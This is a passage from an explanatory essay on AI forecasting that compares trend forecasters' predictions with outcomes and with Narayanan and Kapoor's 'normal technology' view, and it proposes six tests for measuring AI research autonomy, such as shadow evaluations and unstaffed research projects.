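On this evidence, the assistant Narayanan described does not exist yet. A forecaster could answer that coding agents meet his "even for one application" clause, since they went from curiosities to everyday tools in about two years. That argument is fair on cost and context but weaker on reliability, because programmers can check code before they use it, while a traveller may not discover a wrong flight booking until they reach the airport.

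Anthropic's own figures are partial evidence of deference. Claude led about a quarter of the company's research and development in August, but humans supervised it, and the figure doesn't show whether anyone lets Claude spend money.

All these conditions are loosely worded, partly by design. Narayanan thinks forecasters rely too much on narrow yes-or-no questions. He would rather compare whole worldviews against a collection of indicators and use human judgment to decide which fits better. The joint essay shows that narrow questions do miss a lot. But if nobody fixes the indicators and their weights beforehand, each side can later choose the ones that suit it. The joint essay said the two sides were still working together on metrics to distinguish their two futures.

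### How the forecasts have fared

The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were too slow by the widest margin, along with the general public. AI researchers did better but were also too slow. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. These are some of the results:

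| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
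| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey on when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions with a million-dollar prize for each. Their median answer was about 2054, but AI solved one in September 2026.

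Todd blames his low forecasts on two mistakes. He put too little weight on the faster trend that began in 2024, often choosing a number halfway between that trend and the older one. He also misinterpreted benchmark scores, which usually follow a curve where an early rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a later rise from 10% to 20%. A small gain at the bottom of the scale can therefore be a sign of a large one to come.

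Cotra had a similar experience within weeks. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, she admits that her January 2026 forecasts already felt "much too conservative" after Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February. She raised her guess for the year-end time horizon from 24 hours to more than 100, which now looks like an overcorrection because the recent figure is about a working week.

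*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures, though it was closer than its critics expected. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on its measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in July they raised the estimate to 75%. SWE-bench Verified was one of the slower measures. The scenario predicted a best score of 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario.

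The speed-up of AI research, the measure closest to what the two sides disagree about, was behind the scenario's schedule in February. By November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that it was five months ahead. The scenario therefore predicted too much progress on SWE-bench and, if METR is right, too little speed-up in research. This mismatch counts against treating the benchmark as a close guide to research speed-up, and against assuming that real effects always arrive later than scores.

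### Do good forecasts of scores vindicate forecasts of autonomy?

Benchmark gains alone wouldn't settle the disagreement, because forecasting a score and forecasting its consequences are different skills. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites Kokotajlo's 2021 essay predicting what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but his predictions about its effects on society were mostly wrong, as he later conceded.

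A small public tally shows a similar pattern. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions. Only the prediction of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad came true. The failures included predictions that AI would write 90% of code and that agents would join the workforce in 2025. But the site picks the most publicized predictions it can find, and five of them can't show much about forecasters in general. The lack of large effects on jobs and economic growth doesn't count against the forecasters either, since Todd and most others expected none by now.

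Forecasters also have to say what score would amount to autonomy, and that threshold can change. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one after seeing Opus 4.6, because of how impressive the model seemed in use. At the four-month doubling time he was then using, this change alone brings his forecast for the automated coder forward by more than six months. The trend doesn't determine what time horizon is required, so a person could predict every future time horizon correctly and still be wrong about when the automated coder will arrive.

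Cotra quadrupled her guess for the time horizon but left her probability that AI would do all AI research by the end of 2026 at 10%. She thought full automation would take a surprising amount of progress in judgment and creativity, where AI still seemed worse than human researchers. She added that, for the first time, she saw no solid trend that would rule it out by then.

Mathematics is the forecasters' best example of benchmark scores that did predict real work. Todd had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. Then, within weeks of each other, AI reached 94% on FrontierMath and solved hundreds of open problems. But a computer can't check a product plan or a choice of research direction the way it can check a proof, so the example doesn't show that scores will predict real work in those areas too.

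### Six tests

Better tests would measure autonomy directly. The expectations below are inferences from each side's arguments, not published forecasts. Both sides should be free to correct them before any results come in.

| Test | Trend forecasters expect | Narayanan and Kapoor expect | Would count against the forecasters | Would count against Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent papers in shadow evaluations | Experts soon accept most of them | Experts accept a few, mainly modest extensions of known work | Acceptances are still rare in 2028 | Experts accept most papers, across many topics |
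| Code merged without human edits | The share rises towards 100%, even for large changes | The share rises for small, clear changes | The share stalls while test scores keep rising | Old, complex projects merge large changes unedited for a year with no rise in faults |
| Long tasks at 99% success | The 99% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon | The 99% horizon lags until agents have learned from real use | The 50% horizon grows tenfold and the 99% horizon hardly moves | A new model does day-long tasks at 99% with no practice in the field |
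| Human interventions per project | They fall towards zero as projects get longer | Restarts disappear, but people still make the main decisions | People still rescue most month-long projects in 2028 | Agents finish month-long projects with vague goals and no advice |
| Model progress at fixed compute | It accelerates as AI takes over research | It accelerates in efficiency but not across the board | AI does most research tasks and progress is no faster | Progress is several times faster, including on open-ended work |
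| Research when staff step back | It continues at nearly the same pace by 2028 | It soon slows or loses direction | It slows sharply in 2028 | It keeps its pace for months |

Outsiders can run the first four tests. Shadow evaluations are the furthest along, because Kirgis and colleagues have published a method that others can repeat with any unpublished paper whose authors agree. Experts have rejected both of the agents' papers so far, but two papers are too few to show with much confidence which view is right. Suppose a new model has a 60% chance of acceptance on each paper if the forecasters are right, and a 10% chance if Narayanan and Kapoor are. Five acceptances out of ten would then favour the forecasters by about 135 to 1, while only one would favour Narayanan and Kapoor by almost 250 to 1. This calculation exaggerates the odds by treating the papers as independent, but ten papers would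 still be enough to change many minds.

Ten would also be a lot of work. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan say their team spent over a hundred hours reading the logs of the first experiments. They want to add "adversarial collaborators", people who disagree with them, to the core team for future evaluations. Adding them would help most if the two groups agreed on the questions, graders and probabilities before the agents started.

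Counts of merged code are hard to interpret, even though so much software development is public, because the work changes as agents improve. Cotra mentions a proposal by the writer Steve Newman to track the share of live GitHub issues that AI resolves. Once agents can fix a certain kind of bug, people hand over every bug of that kind and keep the issues agents can't resolve. Projects may then take on harder work, so the share can stay flat for years while agents get much better. A fairer test would give each new model the same fixed sample of issues from old and new projects and ask maintainers to judge the results. It would also have to follow the merged code for a year, since a firm can raise its share of unedited merges by not reading the code.

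An agent would have to complete 299 tasks in a row without a failure before anybody could be 95% confident that its true success rate is above 99%. If each task took a person eight hours, timing one person on each would cost about $360,000 at $150 an hour. An AI company or a government institute could afford that, but it would be hard for a university. The test should not limit the agent's spending on checking its own work, because Narayanan said a reliable but uneconomic agent would be "super convincing". He doesn't think cost barriers last long.

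Counting interventions costs less but depends more on honest reporting. Evaluators should report how long the project lasted as well as what each person did. If an older agent needs two pieces of advice in a one-day project and a newer one needs eight in a 20-day project, the totals make the newer agent look less autonomous, even though it works five times as long per piece of advice.

### What only the laboratories can measure

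Researchers can measure progress at fixed compute by training one model with last year's methods and another with this year's, on the same chips for the same time, and comparing them. Outsiders can do this on a small scale, as the volunteers in the NanoGPT speedrun do, but only the companies know the methods behind the leading models. The companies track the result. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) mentions that Anthropic showed investors a slide on pretraining efficiency before its share offering.

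A rise in efficiency alone wouldn't settle much, however, because Kapoor and Narayanan already expect one but doubt that such gains will add up to broad self-improvement. The comparison separates the two views only if it includes open-ended work, so a company would have to test both models on something like a shadow evaluation as well as on prediction error.

The last test comes closest to the forecasters' definition of a superhuman AI researcher. No company will dismiss all its human researchers to run it, but a company could take twenty similar projects, withdraw the staff from ten chosen at random, and give each project the same computing power. Graders who didn't know which projects had staff would then compare the results. People would still need to monitor the unstaffed projects for danger, without giving advice, because both camps agree that AI shouldn't control critical systems on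 its own.

Companies have reasons to keep such results private, as Anthropic did with most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Their agreement still allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. A company could go further by publishing only the ratio of the unattended projects' pace to that of the others, which would tell competitors almost nothing about its methods. Both camps have asked for this kind of openness. The joint essay says that rapid gains in secret would be dangerous whichever view is right, and Narayanan told Cotra that he strongly supported letting outsiders see how companies use their own AI.

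The experiment's length would matter as much as its design. A week without staff would prove little, because the agents could spend it finishing experiments people had already planned. After three months, the agents would have to come up with most of the ideas themselves.
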